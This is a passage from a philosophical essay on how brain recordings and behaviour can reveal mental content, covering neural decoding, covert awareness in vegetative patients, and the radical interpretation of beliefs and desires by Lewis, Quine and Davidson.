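| Invariance | With the feature held fixed, does the response stay the same when other features change? | 1 − I(n;r\|s) / H(r\|s) |
| Functionality | Do later processes use the response as information about the feature? | best tested by intervening |

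They illustrate the criteria with someone who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while researchers look for a brain response that represents ripeness. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness.

As a simple example, suppose that half the apples are ripe and red, the other half are unripe and green, and the response occurs for every red apple and no green one. Sensitivity and specificity to ripeness are then both 1, the highest possible score. Invariance to colour is undefined, so the experiment cannot test it. Once we know whether an apple is ripe, the response no longer varies, and the formula divides zero by zero.

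Now suppose the researchers use a variety of apple with equal numbers of ripe red, ripe green, unripe red and unripe green apples, so that colour and ripeness are independent. The researchers can't use the same response to tell whether an apple is ripe, so its sensitivity drops to 0. Its invariance to colour is also 0, because it follows colour completely when ripeness stays the same. The researchers can now see that the response is to colour.

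Decoding accuracy gives a minimum estimate of sensitivity, since a better decoder might extract more. The other criteria need other evidence, and the result always depends on which features the researchers thought to vary. Even in the second experiment, the ripe apples might differ from the unripe ones in softness or smell.

Researchers do not agree on how much of this evidence is enough. Pohl and colleagues note that neuroscientists report great uncertainty about what counts as evidence of representation. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey of 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, who read descriptions of brain responses and rated different ways of describing them. Respondents were uncertain which responses involved representations and preferred causal descriptions that did not mention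 representation, with little difference between the three disciplines. These results suggest that readers should look at a paper's experiments before deciding what "represents" means in it, though a survey cannot settle whether brains represent anything.

### Changing the signal in area MT

The most direct way to test functionality is to change the brain activity while keeping the stimulus the same. The experiments on MT that Thomson and Piccinini cite did this. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the task. Monkeys watched a cloud of dots in which some moved together in one direction while the others appeared at random places. The monkeys reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and received a drink when they were right.

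Neurons in MT that prefer the same direction lie together in columns. The scientists could therefore place an electrode in a column, find out which direction its neurons preferred, and pass a small current through it while the dots were on the screen. They did this on half the trials, in random order. They tested 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 30 of them the current significantly changed the monkeys' answers. At 29 of those 30, it made the monkeys more likely to report the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 29 going in the preferred direction would have been about 3 in 100 million.

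The current changed the monkey's choices as much as if another 7.7 per cent of the dots had moved in the preferred direction at one site, and another 20.1 per cent at a second site.

No hidden feature of the display can explain these results, since the display did not depend on the current. Newsome and colleagues think it very unlikely that the current simply made the monkeys move their eyes a certain way, partly because the lights were in different places for different sites, so no direction of motion was consistently paired with one eye movement. The effect also largely or completely disappeared when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field to which the stimulated neurons did not respond, so the activity evidently affected the monkeys' judgements about motion in a particular place.

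The experiment doesn't show whether the current changed how the dots looked to the monkeys or only which answer they inclined towards. The same problem arises when people call a line "long" when it has outward fins. It is also unclear whether the signal represents motion in the room or motion across the retina. The monkeys had to keep their heads and eyes still, so any dot that moved down the screen also moved in a fixed direction across the retina, and the current would have had the same effect either way. An experimenter could try to separate the two by letting the monkeys move their eyes.

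### The butterfly and the butterfly neuron

Even if a brain signal represents a butterfly, it may not have the same content as an experience of a butterfly. Noë and Thompson (2004) raise this objection in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* against what they call the matching-content doctrine. The doctrine holds that each visual experience has a smallest brain system whose activity is enough to produce it, and that this system has the same content as the experience.

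The doctrine's best evidence comes from binocular rivalry. In 1997 Sheinberg and Logothetis reported an experiment in which monkeys pulled one lever when they saw a sunburst pattern and another when they saw a different picture, such as a butterfly. They found neurons in the temporal cortex that responded to particular pictures, then showed a neuron's preferred picture to one eye and the sunburst to the other. About 90 per cent of the neurons fired only during, and just before, the periods when the monkey reported seeing the preferred picture, although both pictures were shown throughout.

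Noë and Thompson accept this finding but distinguish agreement in content from a match in content. A photograph of birds in a blue sky agrees with the sentence "Several birds are flying across a blue sky", but it also shows the exact shade of blue and how the birds are arranged. From a neuron's receptive field, we can learn at most that the neuron responds to a butterfly in a certain part of the scene, but someone who sees a butterfly sees it against a background and in a certain direction from her own body.

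This seems right about single neurons. In *An Information-Based Approach to Consciousness*, Haynes points out that neurons in the higher visual areas respond to a shape whatever its colour, so they cannot explain why a sunburst looks yellow rather than red. But Haynes concludes that a theory must explain every level of the experience, from edges and colours to whole objects. Several areas together might have content as rich as the experience, even if no single neuron does.

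Noë and Thompson doubt that larger groups of neurons would help, because an experience presents things from a point of view, and neurons do not have one. I find this less convincing, because a satnav has no point of view in that sense but can represent a junction as 200 metres ahead and to the left. Their stronger argument is that a neuron's response depends on what the whole animal is doing, including its posture and attention. A receptive field mapped while a monkey stares at a dot may therefore be a poor guide to what the neuron represents at other times.

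### Comparing similarities

Researchers can also link brain activity to experience by comparing the relations among many brain patterns with the relations among many experiences. No single pattern then has to contain everything a person experiences.

Ritchie and colleagues recommend comparing brain patterns with people's judgements of similarity, as an improvement on the decoder's dictum. Researchers ask people how similar stimuli are and arrange the stimuli in a "psychological space", with similar ones close together. They arrange the brain patterns in the same way, often measuring the distance between two patterns as 1 minus their correlation. If the two arrangements agree, the structure of the brain activity can predict people's judgements, which makes it less likely that the decoder has found information the brain does not use. Sha and colleagues compared ratings of animals and objects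 with brain scans, and found that the brain patterns that agreed with the ratings fell mainly along a single scale, which seemed to run from less to more animate. In other studies, people categorised a picture faster when its brain pattern lay further from the decoder's boundary between the categories.

Kamitani and Tong found a similar structure in brain responses to stripes. Similar angles produced similar brain patterns, even though the training procedure treated the eight angles as unrelated categories.

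We cannot always tell from similarity alone which brain pattern goes with which experience. If how similar two sets of stripes look depends only on the angle between them, the eight angles form a ring, because tilting the stripes by 180 degrees brings them back to where they started. An investigator who had one ring of brain patterns and one of experiences, both without labels, could match them in 16 ways that preserve every similarity, using any of eight rotations with or without a mirror reversal. In fact, the visual system treats horizontal and vertical stripes differently from slanted ones. If that is the only irregularity, four of the 16 matches remain possible, and two of those swap horizontal and vertical.

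Kamitani and Tong could label each pattern of brain activity because they knew which stripes were on the screen. Those labels also apply to the experiences if an experience represents the stripes that normally produce it. A philosopher who thinks that vertical stripes might look to one person as horizontal ones look to another will say that the labels describe the stimuli, not the experiences. Other relations, such as those between vision and balance, would presumably rule out such a swap in most cases. But even then the investigator has to assume that two experiences with all the same relations are the same, and cannot test that assumption with similarity judgements.

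### Sentences nobody said aloud

By 2025, decoders could produce whole sentences from imagined speech. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people with severe speech impairments caused by paralysis. The participants imagined saying sentences without trying to speak. The decoder worked in real time with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about 74 per cent of the words right in the best case.

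The researchers still trained the decoder with publicly observable labels. Participants imagined saying sentences shown on a screen, and the researchers used those sentences as labels, just as Kamitani and Tong had used the angles of the stripes. A language model trained on ordinary text also helped turn the decoded speech sounds into likely sentences. The method assumes that participants silently said the sentences they were shown. If someone had silently recited a poem instead and the decoder had produced the poem, the result would have counted as a failure.

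Kunz and colleagues also asked participants to count coloured shapes, without telling them to use inner speech, and found traces of number words in the recordings. This is closer to detecting a thought that had not been shown on a screen. But the researchers could recognise the traces because they knew what the participants were counting and roughly which numbers to expect.

Horikawa's *Mind captioning* (2025) applies a similar approach to pictures, using a decoder that turns fMRI scans into written descriptions of videos people are watching or remembering. The decoder's training data include captions other people wrote for the videos. Two viewers may notice different things in the same scene, but the captions are the same for both, so a good score is stronger evidence that a description fits the video than that it fits what either viewer experienced. Unlike a patient who gives no outward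 response, the viewers can at least say whether the description is right.

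## Unresponsive patients who imagine playing tennis

Some people who survive a severe brain injury open their eyes and go through cycles of sleeping and waking, but never do anything that doctors can recognise as voluntary. Doctors call this a vegetative state. Such a patient gives no reports that researchers could use to label her scans, so they have to start from what they know about other people.

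In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been unresponsive since a traffic accident five months earlier. They put her in an fMRI scanner and repeatedly told her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then rest. At other times they told her to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. During the tennis periods, activity rose in her supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. During the house periods, it rose in other regions, including the parahippocampal gyrus, which is active when people find their way around. Her responses were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 healthy volunteers doing the same tasks. Owen and his colleagues concluded that she had decided to cooperate and that she was, beyond any doubt, aware.

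### From the volunteers to the patient

Their inference has four premises:

1. Healthy people show a certain pattern of brain activity, X, after an instruction to imagine playing tennis.
2. When they show X, they are imagining tennis on purpose.
3. This patient also shows X after the instruction.
4. In this patient, X goes with the same mental activity as in healthy people.
5. She is therefore imagining tennis on purpose.

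Premises 1 and 3 describe public events. Premise 2 rests partly on public events, since volunteers can report afterwards that they followed the instructions, and partly on trusting those reports. Premise 4 is an assumption. We could check it with a healthy volunteer by asking, but this patient cannot answer.

Neuroscientists call inferring mental activity from brain activity "reverse inference". Lutkenoff and Monti (2015), in *Brain Responsiveness After Severe Brain Injury*, explain why this is difficult with a diagram in which five mental states produce only four patterns of brain activity. We can predict the pattern from the mental state, but because two states share a pattern, we cannot tell from that pattern alone which state produced it.

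The tennis pattern also seems to occur when people are not imagining tennis. Nachev and Hacker (2010), in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, point out that the supplementary motor area becomes active when people imagine or perform any kind of action, watch someone else act, or even hold back from acting. So the scan may suggest that the patient is imagining some action, but we infer from the instruction that the action is tennis.

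Supervenience does not support premise 4. Even if physically identical people cannot differ mentally, two brains that both show X can differ physically in almost every other way.

The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks critics have been too hard on reverse inference. In a talk announced in UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025), she argues that "forward inference", from a task to the function of the brain area it activates, is more of a problem than neuroscientists realise. Premise 2 has a problem of this kind, because volunteers who imagine tennis also remember the instruction and concentrate, and a comparison with rest cannot show which of these produced X. Comparing the tennis periods with the house periods helps, because people have to remember and concentrate in both.

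### Could the words have triggered the activity?

The first critics suggested that the patient had not followed any instruction. Greenberg (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, pointed out that the last word of each instruction named what she was supposed to imagine and might have triggered the brain activity unconsciously. Greenberg proposed playing her a sentence with no instruction, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis". Nachev and Husain (2007), in another *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, proposed comparing "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis". They also objected to describing her as having decided to cooperate. If her brain had not responded, nobody would have concluded that she had refused, so the experiment had not tested whether she could choose.

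Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, gave three replies:

- Automatic responses to words usually last a few seconds, but hers lasted for the full 30 seconds, until the researchers told her to rest.
- Automatic responses to words occur in regions that process words, while hers occurred in regions involved in the two imagery tasks.
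- A healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis", without being told to imagine anything, showed no sustained activity in those regions.

The first two replies make it unlikely that a single word caused a brief reflex. The third is weaker because it comes from one person with an undamaged brain. A more informative test would have been to give the patient Nachev and Husain's negative instruction, which contains the same key word but means the opposite.

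Nachev and Hacker later suggested another explanation of the long response. Perhaps the patient could only repeat the activity she had been told to do, and couldn't stop until the next instruction. They compare such a patient to a keyboard with sticky keys. This would explain why the response lasted 30 seconds, but she would still have had to pick out the activity from the words, and so have understood something about tennis. The suggestion is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that she acted on purpose than to the claim that she imagined tennis.

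They also use evidence from people with parietal lobe damage who miss an object on one side when another appears on the other. The missed object still produces strong activity in visual areas. If these people could not speak, someone using Owen's reasoning would conclude that they saw both objects. As with the masked stripes, activity that usually accompanies seeing can occur without it. This makes premise 4 uncertain, although activity caused by a picture is not quite comparable with activity that someone sustains for half a minute after a spoken instruction.

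The Psychologist reported a different doubt from the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache, who asked why the woman did not move on purpose if she was conscious and her motor pathways were undamaged. One answer is that damage at any stage between hearing and moving can stop a person from obeying a command. Another is that some patients do move, but too slightly for anyone at the bedside to notice, so whether they seem unresponsive depends partly on how closely they are observed. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) describes a camera system designed to detect these slight movements.

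### Tennis for yes, the house for no

In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others published a test that deals with the objection about words much better. They first gave the two imagery tasks to 54 patients who were vegetative or showed only slight signs of awareness, and five responded. They then asked one of the five, a man diagnosed as vegetative, six questions about his life, such as "Is your father's name Alexander?" He was to imagine tennis for one answer and his home for the other. When it was time to respond, the researchers said only "answer", not "tennis" or "house".

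On five of the six questions, his brain activity matched one of the two patterns, and each time that pattern corresponded to the correct answer. On the sixth, there was hardly any activity in the relevant regions. Sixteen healthy volunteers had also answered three questions each, and the researchers read every answer correctly from the scans. At the bedside, doctors later found slight, inconsistent signs of awareness in the man but never managed to communicate with him.

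An automatic response to the word "answer" could not explain this, because the word was the same for both answers. *Cogito ergo sum by MRI* (2010), an editorial on the study, allows that activation alone might be no more than "a shadow on a wall" but finds the case for real communication more persuasive. Someone guessing would get five yes-or-no questions right about 3 per cent of the time, which is not negligible. Nachev and Hacker want a much longer series of questions, or words that the patient spells out letter by letter, because a ten-letter word is very unlikely to be produced by chance.

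Whether the patient's answers are correct also doesn't depend on his imagery, since his father's name is a matter of public record. He doesn't even have to imagine tennis to answer. If he misremembered the instruction and imagined badminton, he would probably activate the same region, and his "yes" would still mean yes. Like the beetle in the box, the imagery plays no part in what the signal means, although there would be no signal without some imagery.

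The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the man believes about his father than of what he imagines. Nachev and Hacker would object that a simple computer program could answer six such questions, so the answers show only the minimal abilities needed to give them. But those abilities are considerable, because the man has to understand the question, recall a fact, decide whether the answer is yes or no, and remember which kind of imagery stands for it. His answers leave open whether he does all this consciously.

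Doctors would most like to ask questions whose answers nobody can look up. *Can she hear me?* (2026), a review of research on such patients, asks what they experience and whether they suffer. If a patient signals "no" when asked whether he is in pain, his correct answers about his father are a reason to trust him, much as we trust people who speak. But as Nachev and Hacker note, a wrong signal might come from a mistake in using the code or in what he is trying to say. Researchers can at least tell when an answer about his father is wrong, but they may not be able to tell when an answer about pain is.

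### How often the tests are wrong

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from six centres that had tested patients with fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp), or both. The tasks included imagining playing tennis and imagining opening and closing a hand.

| Group | Tested | Responded in fMRI or EEG |
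|---|---|---|
| Patients who did not follow commands at the bedside | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Patients who did follow commands at the bedside | 112 | 43 (38%) |
| Healthy volunteers, in earlier tests at the centres | 5–16 per test | 70–100% |

About half of the 60 already showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, but did not obey commands, so they were not in a coma or a vegetative state. The share of unresponsive patients who responded also ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patients.

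The second row shows that more than 60 per cent of patients who could follow a command in front of a doctor showed no sign of it in the scanner or the EEG. In the smaller study *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, nine of ten healthy volunteers passed the tennis test, but none of the three patients who followed commands at the bedside did. Bodien and colleagues suggest that keeping up a mental task for minutes is harder than squeezing a hand once, and that their strict statistical thresholds also cause misses. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that a patient cannot understand.

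False positives are harder to count, because nobody knows which unresponsive patients are unable to follow a command. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) took EEG recordings of patients who had received no commands, pretended that commands had come at certain times, and ran ten published analyses on them, so any positive result had to be false. Seven analyses gave positive results for at most 7 per cent of patients, but the other three did so for 14 to 23 per cent. With one of these three, the share rose from 14 per cent after a single run to 63 per cent when one positive result in seven runs was enough.

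One of the three had treated several estimates from the same command as if they were independent. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the analysis gave a false positive for only 0.8 per cent of new patients. It still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients switched between imagining a movement and resting. But in another group, who imagined moving either the left or the right hand, it could tell the two apart in only 4 per cent of patients. A positive result from a comparison with rest may therefore show only that a patient is responding to the command in some way, not that she is imagining the movement.

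These results are for EEG, so they are not direct evidence against Owen's fMRI experiment, and we cannot infer from them how many of Bodien's 60 patients were false positives. A rough calculation shows that this number depends heavily on the false-positive rate. Suppose the tests detect 38 per cent of the unresponsive patients who can follow commands, the same share as among patients who could follow commands at the bedside. If the tests also give a false positive for 5 per cent of the unresponsive patients who can't, then about 60 per cent of the 241 unresponsive patients could follow commands, and more than nine in ten positive results were correct. If the false-positive rate was 20 per cent, just over a quarter could follow commands, and only about four in ten positive results were correct.

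Nachev and Hacker argue that nobody can ever establish these rates for vegetative patients. A test has to be checked against a standard, and they think the standard for mental states is behaviour, which these patients lack. Healthy volunteers can't replace that standard, because the test is meant to find out whether the patients are like them. This seems too pessimistic about detecting whether patients follow commands. Researchers can estimate false positives from recordings made without commands, and misses by testing brain-damaged patients who can still squeeze a hand. But neither method tests whether a response comes with any experience.

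### Is a scanner answer behaviour?

Levin and Aharon (2011), in *What's on Your Mind?*, accept that reverse inference can be useful where behavioural methods are difficult to apply. They deny that it can discover anything about the mind that those methods could not discover in principle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If each type of mental state were identical to a type of brain state, as water is identical to H<sub>2</sub>O, a scan could identify the mental state whatever the person did.
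2. But the same type of mental state can apparently occur with different types of brain state, so this identity theory is false.
3. The reasons for rejecting it support functionalism. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, describes this as the view that each type of mental state consists of a disposition to act in certain ways and to have certain other mental states, given certain sensory inputs.
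4. If functionalism is true, a brain pattern indicates a mental state only if it plays the right role, and researchers have to establish that role through behaviour.
5. Brain scans therefore cannot go beyond the limits of behavioural methods.

A defender of the identity theory might classify brain states more broadly, so that states that look different count as the same type. According to the follow-up *Reverse inference and mind-brain identity* (2015), the only version that may survive the objection uses behaviour to decide which brain states belong together, so interpreting scans would still depend on behaviour.

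The words "in principle" let Levin and Aharon answer the apparent counterexample of Owen's patient, whose doctors had examined her behaviour and missed whatever the scanner found. If her paralysis were cured, she could presumably say that she had been imagining tennis. On a functionalist view, she may be disposed to say so even while her injury prevents it. This reply saves their conclusion but makes it rather weak, because the conclusion no longer concerns what doctors could find out about her in her present condition. The scanner may be the only method that works for that.

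A more interesting reply is that Monti's patient did behave. Nachev and Hacker reject the inference from Owen's experiment, but they accept that a person could communicate through a code of brain activity. Jean-Dominique Bauby, who was almost completely paralysed, dictated a book by blinking, and they think we would have drawn the same conclusion about his mind if he had used brain activity instead. On this view, Monti's patient used the scanner to communicate, much as someone who cannot talk uses a speech synthesiser.

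This is plausible, but not all brain activity can count as behaviour, or Levin and Aharon's conclusion would be true by definition. The man's brain activity counts because it varied with the question, followed an agreed code, and conveyed answers that could be wrong. The activity in Owen's patient followed an instruction but did not convey an answer, so it is closer to a trace of something she was doing than to a message. If she was imagining tennis, the scan revealed something about her mind that her outward behaviour did not.

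Even then, researchers could interpret the trace only because healthy people had said what they were imagining. Levin and Aharon are right that brain scans depend on behaviour in this way, but scans could still reveal more than behaviour does. In Block's description of functionalism, a mental state depends on its relations to other mental states as well as to actions, so two people might behave alike in every test and still differ in how their inner states are connected. Behavioural experiments can reveal some of these connections, for example by measuring how long people take to answer, but functionalism doesn't guarantee that they can reveal them all. A detailed enough record of the brain might show the rest, though it would have to contain far more than which regions are active while someone imagines playing tennis.

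## Karl: solving for beliefs and desires from all the physical facts

Lewis's imaginary investigator has a far more detailed record than any scanner could provide. Lewis supposes that we know everything about Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light, sound and chemicals he takes in, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what would have caused what if things had gone differently. (If Karl has an astral body, the record covers that too.) We know nothing yet about his mind or his language. From the physical facts we have to work out:

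- what he believes and desires, expressed in our language
- what he believes and desires, expressed in his language
- what his sentences mean

If Karl speaks German, we might establish that he believes what he would express by "Der Schnee ist weiss" before we know that this is the belief that snow is white.

Lewis uses the investigator only to ask "how do the facts determine these facts?" Someone with unlimited patience could try every combination of beliefs, desires and meanings and keep the ones that fit Karl. Lewis wants to know what constraints a combination must meet to fit Karl, and how many combinations would meet them.

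### Six constraints

Lewis thinks that a combination has to fit what everybody already takes for granted about people. He lists six principles:

- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place, given his evidence and upbringing.
- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** he tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects other speakers to do the same.
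- **Generativity:** a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires stay the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

On Lewis's view, these principles also define the words "belief" and "desire", so a state that didn't play the role they describe in Karl's life would not be a belief. That is why we can use them to infer his beliefs and desires from the physical facts without having to discover a further fact about him. Lewis deliberately leaves out of the principles anything that only scientists know. The brain still matters, because the physical record shows which of Karl's inner states cause what, but neuroscience does not change the role a state must play to count as a belief.

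### A translator who has only behaviour

In 1960 Quine had set a harder problem, in which a translator has to learn an unknown language by watching what people do and say. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator guesses that the word means "rabbit". She points to other rabbits and to an owl, asking "Gavagai?" each time, and gets a yes for the rabbits and a no for the owl, as she expects. But "undetached rabbit part" would have passed the same tests, since wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one.

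She might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the speaker's expression that she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a "yes" would fit both translations.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because two translators could agree on a complete physics and still translate the same speaker differently. Quine held that the physical facts fix all other facts, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

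That conclusion depends on which physical facts we count. Quine's translator has checked her translations only against behaviour. Suppose the speaker's brain connects "gavagai" with states that track whole animals as they move, and not with states that respond to ears and feet. This would be some reason to prefer "rabbit" as the translation.

Quine left such facts out on the grounds that each of us learns to speak by observing other people and having them correct us. In a passage that Pagin (1995) quotes, he writes that one may or may not be a behaviourist in psychology, but that "in linguistics one has no choice". Learners surely have only this evidence to go on, but other facts may still help settle what they have learned. Two children could receive exactly the same corrections and form different ideas.

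Donald Davidson, who studied with Quine, also limits his interpreter to behaviour but lets her know which sentences a speaker holds true. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter has to work out both at once. Davidson's solution is charity. If a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining, the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes it is raining, and can then work out what the sentence means.

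Charity leaves some choices open. Someone who calls emeralds "blue" may mean green by "blue", or she may have a false belief about emeralds. Davidson thought that there is no fact about which interpretation is right, and that this is as harmless as being able to give a temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Davidson did not expect neuroscience to replace the principle of charity. His 1970 essay "Mental Events" accepts that every mental event is also a physical event but denies that strict laws link mental and physical descriptions. We decide what people believe partly by asking what it would be reasonable for them to believe, and nothing in physics corresponds to being reasonable. So there could be no exact law that everyone in a certain brain state believes it is raining.

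Lewis complains that Davidson relies too much on language. He would rather start with everything Karl does, look for beliefs and desires that make it reasonable, and then work out what Karl's sentences mean. We can use an example about an umbrella to test how much we can learn this way.

### Two Karls and one umbrella

Decision theory makes "good reasons" precise. To find the expected value of an act, we take each way the world might be, multiply how likely the person thinks it is by how much he would value the result, and add up the products. He acts rationally if no alternative has a higher expected value.

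Imagine two men called Karl who are deciding whether to take an umbrella. Karl-50 thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and Karl-25 thinks it is 25 per cent.

| | Karl-50 | Karl-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain / no rain | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
| Value of umbrella in rain / no rain | 6 / 4 | 12 / 8/3 |
| Value of no umbrella in rain / no rain | 0 / 8 | 0 / 16/3 |
| Expected value of umbrella | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 | 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 8/3 = 5 |
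| Expected value of no umbrella | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 16/3 = 4 |

Both men take the umbrella. Karl-25 thinks rain is half as likely as the other man does, but he cares twice as much about having an umbrella if it rains.

This works for every act, not only for umbrellas. The expected value of an act *a* is

p(rain) × u(*a*, rain) + p(dry) × u(*a*, dry)

where p is the credence and u the value. Only the products matter. If we halve the credence in rain and double the value of everything that happens in rain, the first product stays the same. If we multiply the credence in dry weather by 3/2 and all the values in dry weather by 2/3, so does the second. We could give Karl any credence in rain between 0 and 1 and adjust his values to match. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, calls it well known that ordinary choices cannot reveal beliefs unless we assume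 that values do not depend on the state of the world.

Offering the two men bets would not help tell them apart. Suppose that a pound is worth 1 to Karl-50 whatever the weather. After the same adjustment, it is worth 2 to Karl-25 when it rains and 2/3 when it is dry, perhaps because he takes taxis in the rain. Both are then indifferent between winning a pound if it rains and winning a pound if it doesn't. An observer who assumed that a pound is worth the same in all weathers would wrongly conclude that Karl-25, like Karl-50, thinks rain is as likely as not.

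Giving them new evidence would not help either. Suppose both hear a forecast that is twice as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. Karl-50's credence in rain falls to 1/3, and Karl-25's falls to 1/7. For Karl-50, taking the umbrella is now worth about 4.7 and leaving it about 5.3. For Karl-25, the values are 4 and about 4.6, so both leave it at home. As long as they respond to evidence by the usual rule of probability, they will keep making the same choices despite their different credences.

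### What could tell them apart

We could ask each man for his credence. If one says "fifty-fifty" and the other says "one in four", they no longer behave alike. But answering is also an act, and we can learn Karl's credence from his answer only if we assume something about what he wants, namely that he wants to be accurate and wants this equally in all weathers. This is much easier to believe about accuracy than about money, and Lewis's principle of truthfulness contains something like this assumption.

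Tsakas suggests a less direct method. It uses a proxy, meaning some other fact in which Karl has no stake once the weather is settled. A newspaper's forecast might do. An investigator can offer Karl bets on what the newspaper predicted that count only if it rains. Every prize then arrives in the rain, so it no longer matters how much more a pound is worth to him on wet days. Other bets count only if it stays dry. Suppose these bets show that Karl gives a 70 per cent chance that the newspaper predicted rain if it does rain, and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that he knows the newspaper predicts rain on 40 per cent of days and has no other information about today's forecast. If p is his credence in rain, then

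0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.4

so p is 0.25. The bets alone would not have shown this. We also needed to know what Karl thinks about the forecast overall.

We can also use charity to choose between Karl-50 and Karl-25, because the physical record includes Karl's past. If he has seen rain on half of mornings like this one, and we would expect rain half the time on that evidence, charity favours Karl-50. If he has seen it on a quarter of them, charity favours Karl-25. This seems to me the most natural answer, though it will mislead us about anyone who draws odd conclusions from his evidence.

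Brain measurements might also help. Rain should surprise Karl-25 more than Karl-50, so an investigator could look for a stronger response in his brain when the first drops fall. But rain also matters more to Karl-25, so a stronger response might reflect either how unexpected the rain was or how much he minds it. To separate the two, the investigator would have to measure the same signal when something unexpected but unimportant happens, such as a blue bus arriving in place of a red one.

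Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives a reason for looking at other people's brains as well. In a certain model of pocket calculator, one hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. A faulty calculator in the same state has the same number in register 17, even if the fault stops the state from having its usual effects. Lewis now says we should interpret Karl in the same way, by finding the scheme that best interprets human beings in general, as a function of their physical states, and applying it to him. If a certain brain state amounts to a 25 per cent credence in most people, it does so in Karl.

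This prevents us from adjusting Karl's credences and values without regard to anyone else, but we could still adjust everybody's at once. Lewis needs charity again to rule that out, because such an adjustment would leave most people with credences that don't match their evidence.

All of this assumes that the two Karls differ in their past or in their brains. If they are physically identical, then on Lewis's view they cannot differ mentally. In that case, either one column of the table describes both men, or neither column is the uniquely correct description of either man.

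### If Karl may be irrational

So far both Karls have been perfectly rational, but real people are not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer about someone's preferences from complete knowledge of his behaviour if we did not know how rational he was. They describe a person with three elements:

- a policy π, which specifies what he does in every situation
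- a reward function R, which specifies how much he values doing each thing in each situation
- a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all his skill and all his biases

A planner p and a reward function R together explain behaviour, described by a policy π, if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes this true. Their proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is, so behaviour can't rule out any preferences.

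Applied to Karl, the result allows all of the following:

- he wants to stay dry and plans well
- he wants to get wet and always does what serves his wishes worst
- he wants nothing, and carries an umbrella out of habit
- all he wants, at every moment, is to do exactly what he then does

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the third and fourth explanations are simpler than the first, which most people would call the simplest, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each explanation. Any explanation must reproduce Karl's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The third and fourth add almost nothing to such a description. A realistic account of Karl adds a great deal, because it has to say how large each of his biases is. In one experiment, for example, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits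 of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second explanation is about as long as the first, since it only changes two signs.

The claim that a realistic account must be longer is a conjecture, not a theorem, and the whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. But the case of the reversed signs is hard to escape. It would be difficult even with Karl's brain laid open. The idea that he acts from habit would fail if we found that his brain compares possible outcomes before he acts. Suppose, though, that we find a number for each outcome and a mechanism that selects the outcome with the highest one. We could still call the numbers degrees of dislike and say that Karl seeks what he dislikes most. (The small network in the next section also allows more than one reading, although nothing in it is hidden.)

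Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that nobody can deduce these assumptions from observation alone, and that people who agree about what somebody wants must already share some of them.

Lewis could accept the theorem but deny that we are adding anything. If rationalization is part of what "desire" means, then a state that regularly leads Karl away from getting wet is not a desire to get wet, whatever sign we put in front of it. I find this convincing for someone who always acts against his supposed wishes, but less helpful with ordinary weaknesses. A man who leaves his umbrella at home and gets soaked may have misjudged the weather, cared little about getting wet, or forgotten something he cared about, and we can't work out which from the meaning of "desire".

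### What economists and computer scientists have added

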